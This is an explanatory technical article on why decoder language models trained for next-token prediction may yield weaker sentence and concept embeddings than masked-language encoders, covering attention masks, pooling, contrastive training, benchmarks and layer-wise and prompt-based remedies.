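# Why language models trained to generate text may give weaker sentence and concept embeddings than encoder models

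## Embeddings, encoders and decoders: the basic ideas

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings have similar vectors. A sentence embedding represents a sentence or a longer passage, and a concept embedding represents a single word or idea, such as "robin" or "bird". Computers can compare vectors very quickly, and a lot of software relies on this, including search engines that match a question to a page sharing none of its words, tools that group customer complaints by subject, and retrieval-augmented generation systems, which look up relevant documents and give them to a language model before it writes an answer.

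Most embeddings now come from language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text by predicting parts of it. An encoder, such as Google's BERT, learns by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. A decoder, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, learns by predicting each next word from the words before it. The models behind chatbots learn this way too. Many researchers argue that next-word training leaves a model's internal vectors less suited to representing meaning. Yet many of the highest-scoring embedding models of 2026 are decoders that developers have trained further to produce embeddings.

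### Comparing vectors

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top of the fraction is the dot product (the vectors multiplied entry by entry, with the results added up), and the bottom is the product of their lengths. Vectors that point the same way score 1, vectors at right angles score 0, and opposite vectors score −1.

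Suppose a toy model gives "A dog runs in the park" the vector (2, 1, 0), "A puppy races over the grass" the vector (1, 2, 0), and "The bank raised its rates" the vector (0, 1, 2). All three have length √5. The dog and puppy sentences have a dot product of 2×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4, so their cosine is 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. For the dog and bank sentences, the dot product is 1 and the cosine is 0.2. Doubling any of these vectors would not change the cosines, which depend only on direction. Real embeddings contain many more numbers. The models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), built from Alibaba's Qwen3 decoders, produce vectors of 1,024 to 4,096 numbers.

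Embedding each sentence separately is much faster than running the model on every pair. *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) gives the example of finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences. Feeding every pair through BERT takes about 50 million runs of the model, or about 65 hours. Embedding each sentence once takes about five seconds, and computing the cosine similarities then takes about 0.01 seconds.

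Concept embeddings came before sentence embeddings. *LLMs are Also Effective Embedding Models* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes how methods such as word2vec and GloVe learned one vector per word, and how people averaged these to make sentence vectors. A single vector per word represents ambiguous words poorly, because the "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money share the same vector. Language models still have a table of such vectors, called static embeddings, at their input, but they then revise each vector according to the surrounding words. A vector for "robin" taken from a language model can therefore be either the static embedding or a later, contextual one, and the two can behave quite differently.

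### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up the static embedding of each. A stack of layers then updates the vectors one layer at a time. The vector that the model holds for one token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. In the notation of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, the hidden state of token *n* after layer *l* is

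$$x_n^{l}=x_n^{l-1}+a_n^{l}+f_n^{l}$$

so each layer adds two things to what was already there. The term *f* comes from a small network that processes every token separately. The term *a* comes from attention, the only step at which information moves from one token to another.

Attention works like this. From each token's current hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update token *n*, the layer takes the dot product of its query with the key of every available token *j*, turns those scores into weights that add up to one, and forms the weighted sum of the values:

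$$\alpha_{n,j}=\frac{\exp(q_n\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_n\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad z_n=\sum_j \alpha_{n,j}\,v_j$$

Here *d* is the dimension of the query and key vectors. A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, called heads, and an output matrix combines their results into *a*. Roughly speaking, the attention weights determine where a token receives information from, and the values contain that information.

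Encoders and decoders differ in which tokens each token can attend to. In an encoder, every token can attend to every other. A decoder has a causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Each row below shows which words in the sentence "The early bird catches worms" can contribute to the vector of the word at the row's left, treating each word as one token. A filled circle marks a link that exists with or without the causal mask, and an open circle marks one that the mask removes.

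| | The | early | bird | catches | worms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The** | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| **early** | ● | ● | ○ | ○ | ○ |
| **bird** | ● | ● | ● | ○ | ○ |
| **catches** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ○ |
| **worms** | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● |

The mask leaves 15 of the 25 links. Under it, the vector for "early" is the same whether the sentence continues "bird catches worms" or "train to Leeds was cancelled". Adding layers does not change this, because the mask applies in every layer. Only the vector for "worms" can draw on the whole sentence. The mask stops a model that is learning to predict the next word from reading that word in its input.

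### Two ways to train

Causal language modelling (CLM), also called next-token prediction, is the training that makes a decoder. For a text of *T* tokens, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write its loss, the quantity that training reduces, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLM}}=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

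Masked language modelling (MLM), the training that makes an encoder, hides a random set *M* of tokens behind a placeholder and has the model restore them. Writing $\tilde{x}$ for the text with its gaps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}=-\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid \tilde{x})$$

In both formulas, the loss is higher when the model gives the right word a lower probability. The loss for a word is 0.69 if its probability is 0.5, and 4.61 if its probability is 0.01.

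Given the sentence "The early bird catches worms", a decoder predicts "early" from "The", "bird" from "The early", "catches" from "The early bird", and so on. A start marker lets it predict "The" as well. An encoder might be given "The ___ bird catches ___" and have to restore "early" and "worms". To fill the first gap, it can use the later words "bird catches", which a decoder can't use when predicting "early".

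Encoders also learn from fewer predictions than decoders do on the same text. BERT's developers hid 15% of tokens, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gives an encoder about 150 predictions to learn from, while a decoder gets one at practically every token. Tao and colleagues consider this an advantage for CLM, which gets more out of the same text. It also makes a fair comparison harder, because models trained on the same amount of text receive different amounts of feedback. In *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?*, Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues (2026) matched encoders and decoders on nearly everything else but kept this difference because they considered it inherent to the two objectives.

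Neither loss is about whole sentences, and neither rewards a model for giving two paraphrases similar vectors. A decoder uses the last layer's hidden state to predict the next token. It compares the hidden state with each vocabulary token's output vector, called the unembedding vector, and gives closer matches a higher probability. BERT is partly an exception to this focus on tokens, because its second training task involves whole sentences. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2026) describes this task, in which the model uses the vector of a special first token to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The task does not test similarity of meaning, since "I need an umbrella" could follow "It is raining" but does not mean the same thing.

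In this literature, "encoder" and "decoder" describe how a model was trained, which may differ from how it runs afterwards. Okada and colleagues define the two families by masked language modeling (MLM) and causal language modeling (CLM), and they switch their decoders to two-way attention before training them for embedding. An adapted decoder is a decoder that has been trained further to produce embeddings, whether or not its developers removed the causal mask.

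### From token vectors to one trained vector

A model produces one hidden state per token, and an embedding is a single vector for the whole text, so something has to combine them. This step is pooling. Mean pooling averages the final hidden states, and last-token pooling keeps only the final one:

$$e_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_t,\qquad e_{\text{last}}=h_T$$

With BERT-like encoders, people also use the vector of the special first token. In a model with a causal mask, both mean pooling and last-token pooling have drawbacks. Mean pooling includes vectors from early tokens, which had no access to most of the sentence, while last-token pooling relies on a single vector trained to predict the next token. Developers of adapted decoders have used both methods. Zhang and colleagues kept the causal mask in the Qwen3 Embedding models and used the hidden state of an end marker placed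 after the text. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026), a family of adapted decoders, drops the mask, as the earlier conversion recipe LLM2Vec did, and uses mean pooling.

Pooling alone gives an embedding without further training. To get a good one, developers nearly always add contrastive training, which pulls the vectors of matching texts together and pushes others apart. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced the standard loss, InfoNCE, which trains the model to pick the one true match out of *N* candidates.

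 In the form that Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, use, the loss for text *i* with matching text *i*⁺ in a batch of *N* pairs is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(e_i,e_i^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\cos(e_i,e_j^{+})/\tau)}$$

The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to small differences in cosine. For example, in a batch of three with τ = 0.1, the dog sentence might have a cosine of 0.8 with its match, the puppy sentence, and 0.4 and 0.2 with two unrelated sentences. Dividing by τ gives 8, 4 and 2, whose exponentials are about 2,981, 54.6 and 7.4. The match accounts for 2,981 of the total of 3,043, or 98%, and the loss is only 0.02. If the two largest cosines were swapped, so that the match scored 0.4 and an unrelated sentence 0.8, the match's share would fall to 1.8% and the loss would rise to 4.02. Training would then change the model's weights to raise the match's cosine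 and lower the unrelated sentence's.

The pairs can come from many sources. Gao and colleagues got useful ones by running the same sentence through BERT twice with different random parts of the network switched off. They got better ones from pairs that people had labelled to show that one sentence follows logically from the other, with contradictions as difficult non-matches. A larger Qwen3 model wrote about 150 million training pairs for the Qwen3 Embedding models.

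### How researchers score embeddings

Semantic textual similarity (STS) is the oldest of the common tests. People rate pairs of sentences, typically from 0 to 5, and the score is the Spearman rank correlation between their ratings and the model's cosines, usually multiplied by 100. Only the order matters, so if people rate three pairs 4.8, 3.0 and 0.5, a model that gives them cosines of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.93 gets a perfect score.

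Retrieval tests are closer to what search engines do. The model embeds a query and a collection of documents, ranks the documents by cosine, and receives a score called nDCG@10, which rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results:

$$\text{DCG@10}=\sum_{r=1}^{10}\frac{\text{rel}_r}{\log_2(r+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@10}=\frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{best possible DCG@10}}$$

Here rel is the relevance of the document at rank *r*. With a single relevant document, the score is 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes third, and 0 if it comes eleventh.

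For classification, testers train a simple classifier on the embeddings and measure its accuracy. For clustering, they group the embeddings with an algorithm and use a score called the V-measure to check how well the groups match the true categories.

*MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022) combined these and four other task types into the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark, which has 58 datasets. *MMTEB* (Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues, 2025) expanded it to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages and cut the English part to 41 tasks that take less compute to run. This breadth is needed because a model can do well on one kind of task and badly on another. In the 2022 results, the version of SimCSE trained without labels scored higher than averaged GloVe word vectors on STS (74.33 to 61.85) but lower on retrieval (20.29 to 21.62). Anyone who claims that one model has "better embeddings"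 than another should therefore specify the tasks.

### Raw models and trained models

Decoders produce poor sentence vectors straight after pre-training, but so do encoders, as Reimers and Gurevych showed in 2019. It is therefore unfair to compare a raw decoder with a well-known encoder-based embedding model, which has been trained further, and blame the decoder's pre-training for the difference. The table gives average scores on the same seven STS datasets, from tests by Reimers and Gurevych and by Gao and colleagues.

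| Source of the sentence vector | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Raw BERT, special first token | 29.19 |
| Raw BERT, mean of final hidden states | 54.81 |
| Raw BERT, mean over first and last layers | 56.70 |
| GloVe word vectors, averaged | 61.32 |
| BERT after Sentence-BERT training | 74.89 |
| BERT after SimCSE training, no labels | 76.25 |
| BERT after SimCSE training, labelled pairs | 81.57 |

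Raw BERT has two-way attention and MLM training, yet its sentence embeddings do worse than an average of word vectors that ignore context. Its worst embedding comes from the special first token, which the sentence-level task had trained. The Sentence-BERT recipe trains the model to classify whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, which adds about 20 points in less than 20 minutes. Comparing raw BERT with this trained version would therefore show a gap of 20 points or more, even though both start from the same model.

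Gao and colleagues connect part of the problem to anisotropy, the tendency of raw vectors to crowd into a narrow cone, so that even unrelated sentences have high cosine similarity. Contrastive training spreads the vectors out. Raw encoder vectors therefore share at least some of the problems of raw decoder vectors, and a fair test must compare raw with raw or trained with trained. These two comparisons can give different results, because the first measures how useful the vectors are straight after pre-training and the second measures how good a starting point pre-training provides for further training.

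### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about how much the kind of pre-training matters. One view is that training for generation weakens embeddings, because the final hidden state is trained to predict the next word and earlier words cannot attend to later ones. Another is that the meaning is present but read from the wrong place. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, Zhang and colleagues report that a decoder's attention values capture sentence meaning better than its hidden states do. A third view is that pre-training scale and later adaptation matter more than the choice between MLM and CLM, and the main evidence for it is the high scores of adapted decoders. But Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues point out that the record results had come from decoders far larger than typical encoders and trained on far more text, so the high scores could be due to next-token prediction or simply to scale.

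## The case that training for generation weakens embeddings

There are two arguments that training for generation weakens embeddings. One is about the causal mask and the other is about the next-token loss, and either could be right without the other.

### One-way attention

A decoder computes each word's vector from that word and the words before it, so later context cannot change the vector. In "The bank was steep and muddy", the word "steep" shows that the bank belongs to a river, but a decoder computes the vector for "bank" from "The bank" alone. It therefore gives the words "The bank was" the same vectors here as in "The bank was closed on Sunday", while an encoder can give them different ones. According to *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), which examines word vectors in language models, this is why researchers often consider decoders a poor choice for embedding.

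Mean pooling averages the unsettled vectors in with the rest. Call the average of the first three vectors *s*, and the average of the last three *a* in the river sentence and *b* in the money sentence. Suppose all three have length 1 and lie at right angles, so that the two endings have nothing in common. The cosine between the sentence embeddings is still

$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{s+a}{2},\tfrac{s+b}{2}\right)=\frac{s\cdot s}{\|s+a\|\,\|s+b\|}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=0.5$$

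and all of it comes from the shared opening.

Springer, Kotha and colleagues (2024), in *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings*, tested whether this happens in practice. They used Mistral-7B, a decoder with about seven billion parameters, and had GPT-4 write sets of three sentences: a query, a paraphrase of it, and a distractor that matched the query in one half and differed in the other. For example, "She loves summer for the warm evenings" has the same opening as "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" but makes a different point. With mean pooling, the model often picked the distractor over the paraphrase when the difference came in the second half, but did well when it came in the first half. The second result serves as a control, because a model that was bad at judging similarity in general would have failed both times.

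They then fed each sentence to the model twice, with an instruction to rewrite it, and pooled only the second copy. The mask still applies, but every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. These "echo embeddings" captured differences in the second half of the sentence. The table gives scores on part of MTEB for Mistral-7B without any embedding training.

| How the vector is made | STS | Retrieval | Average over all task types |
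|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all tokens | 56.97 | 20.35 | 45.88 |
| Last token | 33.97 | 2.60 | 32.52 |
| Mean over the second copy | 72.40 | 23.61 | 55.07 |
| Last token of the second copy | 39.14 | 2.97 | 36.60 |
| Last token, after a request for a one-word summary | 70.13 | 19.13 | 54.96 |

Repetition added 15 points on STS. In one STS dataset, it helped most with a pair of sentences that start almost identically but that people rated 0 out of 5 for similarity: "The best thing you can do is to know your stuff" and "The best thing to do is to overcome the fussiness". With LLaMA-2 7B, however, repetition raised the average score from 44.65 to 50.26 but lowered the retrieval score from 18.63 to 16.12.

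Last-token pooling only partly avoids the problem. The last word, "muddy", can attend to every earlier word, but its vector has to represent the whole sentence, and the information it gets from those words is incomplete. When "muddy" attends to "bank", it gets a value vector that the model computed from "The bank" alone. *ReverseEOL* (2026) identifies this as the basic weakness of last-token embeddings, and tries to offset it by embedding the text forwards and backwards and averaging the two vectors. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) instead adds summary tokens for blocks of text, which let information from later text reach earlier positions.

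A last-token vector also depends heavily on which token comes last. When Springer and colleagues added one random token to the end of each test sentence, last-token pooling performed poorly, while mean-pooled echo embeddings held up. On real tasks, the last token did much worse than the mean, as the table shows. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in *LLM-based Embeddings*. Across 14 tasks, LLaMA-2 averaged 33.05 with the last token and 40.46 with a weighted mean, while Qwen3 averaged 23.93 with the last token and 28.03 with the weighted mean.

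Contrastive training removes most of this difference. Springer and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the same data with and without repetition, using last-token pooling both times. On the full English MTEB, the model averaged 64.68 with repetition and 63.98 without. The researchers suggest two reasons for the remaining gap but did not test which is right. The last token may still draw on incomplete earlier vectors, or the version without repetition may have started training from a worse point. The advantage of repetition fell from about nine points before contrastive training to less than one after it, although the two comparisons used different pooling and different sets of tasks.

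### The next-token target

The second argument would apply even if every token could see the whole sentence. Let *h* be the last layer's hidden state at some position, *w*ᵥ the unembedding vector of token *v*, and *y* the token that actually comes next. The model's probability for each token, and the loss, are

$$p_v=\frac{\exp(w_v\cdot h)}{\sum_u \exp(w_u\cdot h)},\qquad \ell=-\log p_y=-\,w_y\cdot h+\log\sum_u \exp(w_u\cdot h)$$

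To see how training changes *h*, differentiate the loss with respect to it. The first term gives −*w*ᵧ. The second gives each unembedding vector weighted by its exponential and divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is the same as weighting it by its probability. So

$$\nabla_h \ell=\sum_v p_v\,w_v-w_y$$

The gradient is the average of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the model's predicted probabilities, minus the unembedding vector of the true next token. Training adjusts the model's weights to move *h* in the opposite direction, towards the true token's vector and away from that average.

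For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with unembedding vectors (2, 0) for "done", (1, 1) for "complete" and (0, 2) for "muddy", and *h* starts at (0, 0). Each token has a probability of 1/3, so the expected vector is (1, 1). If the true next token is "done", the gradient is (1, 1) − (2, 0) = (−1, 1). A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 moves *h* to (1, −1). The probability of "done" rises to 0.87, and the loss falls from 1.10 to 0.14.

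No other sentence appears anywhere in this formula. If the same context occurs many times and token *v* follows it with frequency *q*ᵥ, the average gradient is

$$\sum_v (p_v-q_v)\,w_v$$

which is zero once the predicted probabilities match the real ones. Two sentences with the same next-token probabilities can therefore share a hidden state at no cost, however different their meanings. The reverse also holds. "Her brother is tall" and "She has a tall brother" mean nearly the same, but "who" is a likely next word only after the second. Since the probabilities depend on *h* alone, a model that predicts well has to give the two sentences different final hidden states.

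Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with two sentences that share a likely ending. In one, a merger wins approval after months of negotiations, and "the CEO said the deal was done". In the other, a patient is stable after months of recovery, and "the surgeon said the procedure was done". Just before the last word, "done", "complete" and "successful" are all plausible in both. The loss therefore does little to keep the two hidden states apart, although one sentence is about business and the other about medicine. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the states may become close. In practice the probabilities would not match exactly, since "signed" fits a deal but usually not a procedure.

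They also show that next-token prediction is already a kind of contrastive training. The next-token loss has the form of InfoNCE, with the hidden state as the query, the true next token's unembedding vector as the match, and the unembedding vectors of the rest of the vocabulary as the non-matches. The important difference from embedding training is that the match is a single token rather than another text with a related meaning.

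Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) give a stricter version of the merger example in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*. They study a simplified model in which training can set each context's vector freely, without a transformer computing it. They prove that, as the penalty on large vectors shrinks to zero, the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens can end up pointing in the same direction, so their cosine would approach 1. This can happen even if the probabilities within the set differ, because the part of the vector that encodes those differences becomes negligible relative to the rest.

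Other theoretical work is more favourable to next-token training. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) describes earlier studies in which overlapping next-token probabilities lead a model to arrange different contexts meaningfully. For example, "The surgeon put on her" and "The nurse put on his" have similar likely next words and related subjects. The paper itself examines when a meaningful arrangement can still emerge during training in the harder case where each context has only one next token.

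There is some direct evidence that final hidden states specialise in the next word. Zhang and colleagues cut long texts after 50 to 150 tokens and used the unembedding vectors to read predictions from the last hidden state. They scored the predictions by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right token always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. The score was above 0.7 for the next token and dropped sharply for the one after. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the model learned its unembedding vectors to predict the next token, so another way of reading the hidden state might recover more about later ones.

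### How far the two arguments go

Both arguments show only that good sentence vectors aren't guaranteed, so a decoder may still produce them. In the river sentence, the vectors for "steep" and "muddy" can draw on "bank", and mean pooling averages them with the vectors computed before the meaning of "bank" was clear. Earlier text also often settles a word's meaning. If the passage begins "We walked down to the river", a decoder already has the context to interpret "bank" when it reaches the word.

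The gradient argument is also much stronger for the last layer than for the others. Nothing uses the last layer's hidden state except the prediction of the next token. In an earlier layer, later tokens can attend to "bank", so their predictions help to shape its vector too. If ℓᵢ is the loss for the prediction made at position *i*, then for any layer *l* before the last,

$$\nabla_{x_t^{l}}\sum_i \ell_i=\sum_{i\ge t}\nabla_{x_t^{l}}\,\ell_i$$

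The sum includes every prediction from position *t* onwards, and training pushes the earlier-layer vector to contain whatever helps with any of them. This is one reason researchers look for meaning in middle layers and value vectors. It also fits the finding in *Layer-Aware Embedding Fusion for LLMs in Text Classifications* (Gwak and Jung, 2025) that classification accuracy drops slightly at the final layer of several decoders.

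Predicting a long continuation also takes far more information than predicting one word. The merger and surgeon sentences may share a last word, but they will probably continue differently, one perhaps with share prices and the other with a discharge date. To predict both continuations well, a decoder has to keep the difference between a merger and an operation somewhere in its vectors.

Zhang and colleagues base a definition of meaning on this. In truth-conditional semantics, a theory associated with the philosopher Donald Davidson, a sentence's meaning is the set of conditions under which it is true. Nobody can list all those conditions, so Zhang and colleagues approximate them with the probabilities of possible continuations. The approximation is imperfect because continuations also depend on style. A formal sentence and its slangy paraphrase are true under the same conditions, but different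 text tends to follow them. Some experimental evidence does support the idea that continuations carry meaning. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that averaging hidden states over the tokens a model generates captures the meaning of the input better than any single token's hidden state does.

The last row of the table also supports this. Springer and colleagues used an existing method that asks the model to summarise the text in one word and takes the hidden state from which it would predict that word. The average was 54.96, against 32.52 for an ordinary last token of the same model. If a final hidden state mostly represents the next word, making that word a summary should bring more of the sentence's meaning into the hidden state. The higher score suggests that the model had much of this meaning available but did not represent it at the last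 position when the text ended ordinarily.

Masked language modelling (MLM) also has a word-level target, so the gradient argument applies to encoders too. The derivation is the same if *h* is the final hidden state at a gap and *y* is the hidden word. If "done" is hidden in the merger and surgeon sentences, an encoder has the same reason as a decoder to make the two states similar, because the only extra context it sees is a full stop. Okada and colleagues nevertheless think the objective is the main reason encoders beat decoders when both start from random weights, because MLM trains each vector with context from both sides. Their explanation therefore attributes the decoders' disadvantage to one-way context.

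Zhang, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Look Ahead or Look Around?*, give a different reason why MLM might produce better vectors. They model training as a network that links each text to the words predicted from it. Two texts are connected if a chain of links joins them, such as through a shared word. Masked training hides words in varying positions, so each text gets links to many words, while next-token training always predicts the word in one fixed position. They prove, for a simplified loss, an upper limit on the error of a linear classifier that uses the trained vectors. The limit is lower when the network is better connected, as measured by lower singular values of its link matrix. In their toy language, with texts of ten words and three hidden, the singular values that differ are 1 for next-token training and about 0.51 for masked training.

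They also compared two real models of similar size. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the masked model scored 80.5 and the next-token model scored 72.8. The argument that masked training has an advantage is serious, but it has gaps. A lower limit on the error does not prove that the error itself is lower. The toy language also exaggerates the difference by using a separate vocabulary for each position. In real text, the same word can follow both a short opening and a long one, which connects them. Finally, they estimated connectivity in trained models from the average similarity between the vectors of different texts, which would also be raised by anisotropy, the crowding of raw vectors into a narrow cone.

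Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, raise another concern about the gradient. There is one prediction error *p*ᵥ − *q*ᵥ for every token in the vocabulary, often tens of thousands in all, while *h* usually has at most a few thousand numbers. Much of the error signal therefore cannot pass back through the unembedding vectors to *h*. In five families of decoders, they found that 95–99% of its size was lost. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, replies that the missing part still trains the unembedding vectors, and that experiments do not establish that the bottleneck is harmful. This dispute matters little for comparing encoders with decoders, since masked models use the same kind of output layer.

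### What accurate token prediction recovers

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (Wang, 2026) examines what a model must have learned if it predicts tokens accurately. The theory covers both kinds of training, because the context can be either the preceding tokens or the visible tokens around a gap. Its main result is that words used in similar contexts must have similar unembedding vectors. This connects the vectors to meaning, because the distributional hypothesis in linguistics holds that such words tend to have similar meanings.

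The proof starts from Bayes' rule. The probability of a context given a word equals the probability of the word given the context, times the probability of the context, divided by the overall frequency of the word. A model that accurately predicts words from contexts therefore also captures which contexts each word appears in, at least for common words. Wang compares two words by the Hellinger distance *H* between their distributions over contexts *c*:

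$$H^2(v_1,v_2)=1-\sum_c \sqrt{P(c\mid v_1)\,P(c\mid v_2)}$$

It is 0 if the words appear in exactly the same contexts with the same probabilities, and 1 if they share no contexts.

Three assumptions do most of the work. The average prediction error is at most ε, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. The model scores tokens by dot products and a softmax, as ordinary language models do. And the context vectors vary enough, but not without limit, in every direction in which unembedding vectors differ. The constants *b* and *B* express the lower and upper limits. If *D* is the squared distance between the unembedding vectors of two tokens, and *p*ₘᵢₙ is the frequency of the rarer one, then

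$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2D/8}}-\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}}\;\le\; H(v_1,v_2)\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2D/8}}+\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}}$$

With no prediction error, two tokens have the same vector exactly when they have the same distribution over contexts. By this theorem, next-token training and masked training both recover a kind of semantic geometry.

The error term limits this guarantee for real vocabularies. *H* never exceeds 1, so the inequality is uninformative unless ε is smaller than *p*ₘᵢₙ. If "robin" makes up one in 100,000 tokens, the average error would have to be below 0.00001. Wang acknowledges that the result is unreliable for rare words. The analysis also assumes effectively unlimited training data and does not cover how much text a model would need.

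Wang also proves guarantees for three uses of the trained vectors: generating plausible tokens, clustering words into communities, and classifying tokens with a linear classifier. None of these involves comparing whole sentences, but the last is closest to an embedding test. For example, the classifier might have to decide from the context "traveled to" whether the next word is a place name. Its error comes close to the lowest possible if the model predicts tokens accurately, words that favour the same label appear in similar contexts, the labels fit the evidence those words provide, and there are enough labelled examples.

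Wang tested the theory in a small simulation where the true answers could be calculated. The simulation used an artificial language with 48 tokens in 16 groups of three synonyms, in which each token depended on the three before it. Wang trained a tiny transformer with 16-dimensional vectors on 500,000 examples of next-token prediction, without showing it the groups. Across the 120 pairs of groups, the distances between the learned vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences in context, and the match improved as prediction error fell.

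This result is better than the theorem guarantees. The lowest prediction error Wang reports for any version of the model is 0.074, and an average token in a 48-token language has a frequency of about 0.021. The error term for two such tokens is about 1.9, which is too large for the inequality to constrain them, yet the vectors still recovered much of the structure. The simulation supports the idea that prediction can teach similarity between words, but it did not include masked training, so it cannot show which objective teaches it better.

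Wang also points out that token prediction does not fix the shape of the space in which the vectors lie. Multiply every context vector by an invertible matrix *A*, and every unembedding vector by the transposed inverse of *A*, and all the dot products stay the same:

$$(A^{-\top}w_v)\cdot(Ah)=w_v\cdot h$$

Stretching one axis of the context vectors doesn't change a model's predictions or loss if the unembedding vectors shrink along that axis by the same factor, but it can greatly change the cosines between contexts. For example, the context vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. Multiplying their first entries by ten gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, and dividing the first entry of every unembedding vector by ten compensates exactly. Two models could therefore predict equally well even though the same pair of contexts looks unrelated in one and almost identical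 in the other. Because a linear classifier can undo the stretch and plain cosine similarity can't, a low STS score from raw vectors, whether from a decoder or an encoder, isn't enough to show that the meaning is missing.

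## The case that the meaning is present but read from the wrong place

To continue a report about a merger differently from one about an operation, a decoder needs vectors that distinguish the two subjects. Some researchers conclude that decoders represent sentence meaning well, and that the usual embeddings are poor because they come from the last layer's hidden state, the vector most closely tied to the next word.

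In one sense the meaning must be present, because the input tokens already contain all the information the model could get about a sentence, and the layers only transform it. The question is whether a simple method, such as averaging some vectors and comparing them by cosine, can recover the meaning without further training. Researchers have tried reading from a different layer, changing the input text, using a different kind of vector and removing some directions from the vectors.

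### Earlier layers

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested each layer's output as an embedding on 32 MTEB tasks, which covered similarity, classification, clustering and reranking, but not retrieval. The models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, which predicts the next token without attention. On nearly every task, some earlier layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

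Picking the best layer after seeing the scores slightly exaggerates its advantage over the last layer. In a 24-layer model, any of the 23 other layers could beat the last one by chance. This could explain part of a 2% gain but could hardly explain a 16% gain.

BERT shows the same pattern, so a weak last layer is not limited to models trained to generate text. This is probably because masked training also trains the last layer to predict individual words. But BERT was the only masked encoder in the comparison, and newer encoders might behave differently.

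The models do differ in how varied their token vectors are at each depth. Skean and colleagues measured this with an entropy. They took the dot products between all the token vectors of a text, computed the eigenvalues λ of the resulting matrix, and calculated

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

For example, two identical token vectors of length 1 give eigenvalues of 2 and 0, and an entropy of 0. If the two vectors are at right angles, both eigenvalues are 1 and the entropy is 0.69. The entropy drops sharply in Pythia's middle layers but stays high throughout BERT.

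Skean and colleagues attribute the drop to next-token training and cite image models as evidence. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, shows a similar drop after its accuracy peaks in the middle layers. In four image models with other training methods, including two that restore masked patches, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. The image results suggest that training a model to predict what comes next weakens its last layer, while BERT suggests that this isn't the only cause. BERT is more relevant to text embeddings, but each side of this comparison depends heavily on one model.

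### Changing the input

Another approach is to change the text so that the last hidden state has to represent the whole sentence. PromptEOL, the method behind the one-word summaries in the previous section, works in three steps:

1. Put the sentence into a template: This sentence: "The little dog is chasing a cat" means in one word: "
2. Run the model on the whole template.
3. Use the hidden state of the last token, the opening quotation mark, as the embedding.

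The model never has to write the word. Its hidden state at that point determines a probability for every word in the vocabulary, so "chase", "dog" and "pursuit" can all be likely, and two sentences with the same most likely word can still have different embeddings.

MetaEOL averages the embeddings from eight prompts written for different tasks. Repetition, the method behind echo embeddings, also works with a one-word prompt. *ReverseEOL* averages a forward and a backward embedding, using the one-word prompt for both. In reverse, "The little dog is chasing a cat" becomes "cat a chasing is dog little The", which the template labels a "reversed sentence". The vector for "dog" can draw only on "The little" and the template's opening words in the forward version, but it can draw on "cat a chasing is" in the reversed one.

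The table gives the average scores on seven STS datasets that *ReverseEOL* reports for LLaMA-2 7B.

| How the vector is made | Average STS score |
|---|---|
| Last token, no prompt | 31.88 |
| Mean of all tokens, no prompt | 47.06 |
| One-word prompt, words shuffled at random | 65.70 |
| One-word prompt, words reversed | 71.30 |
| One-word prompt (PromptEOL) | 74.88 |
| One-word prompt after giving the text twice | 75.17 |
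| Average over eight prompts (MetaEOL) | 77.95 |
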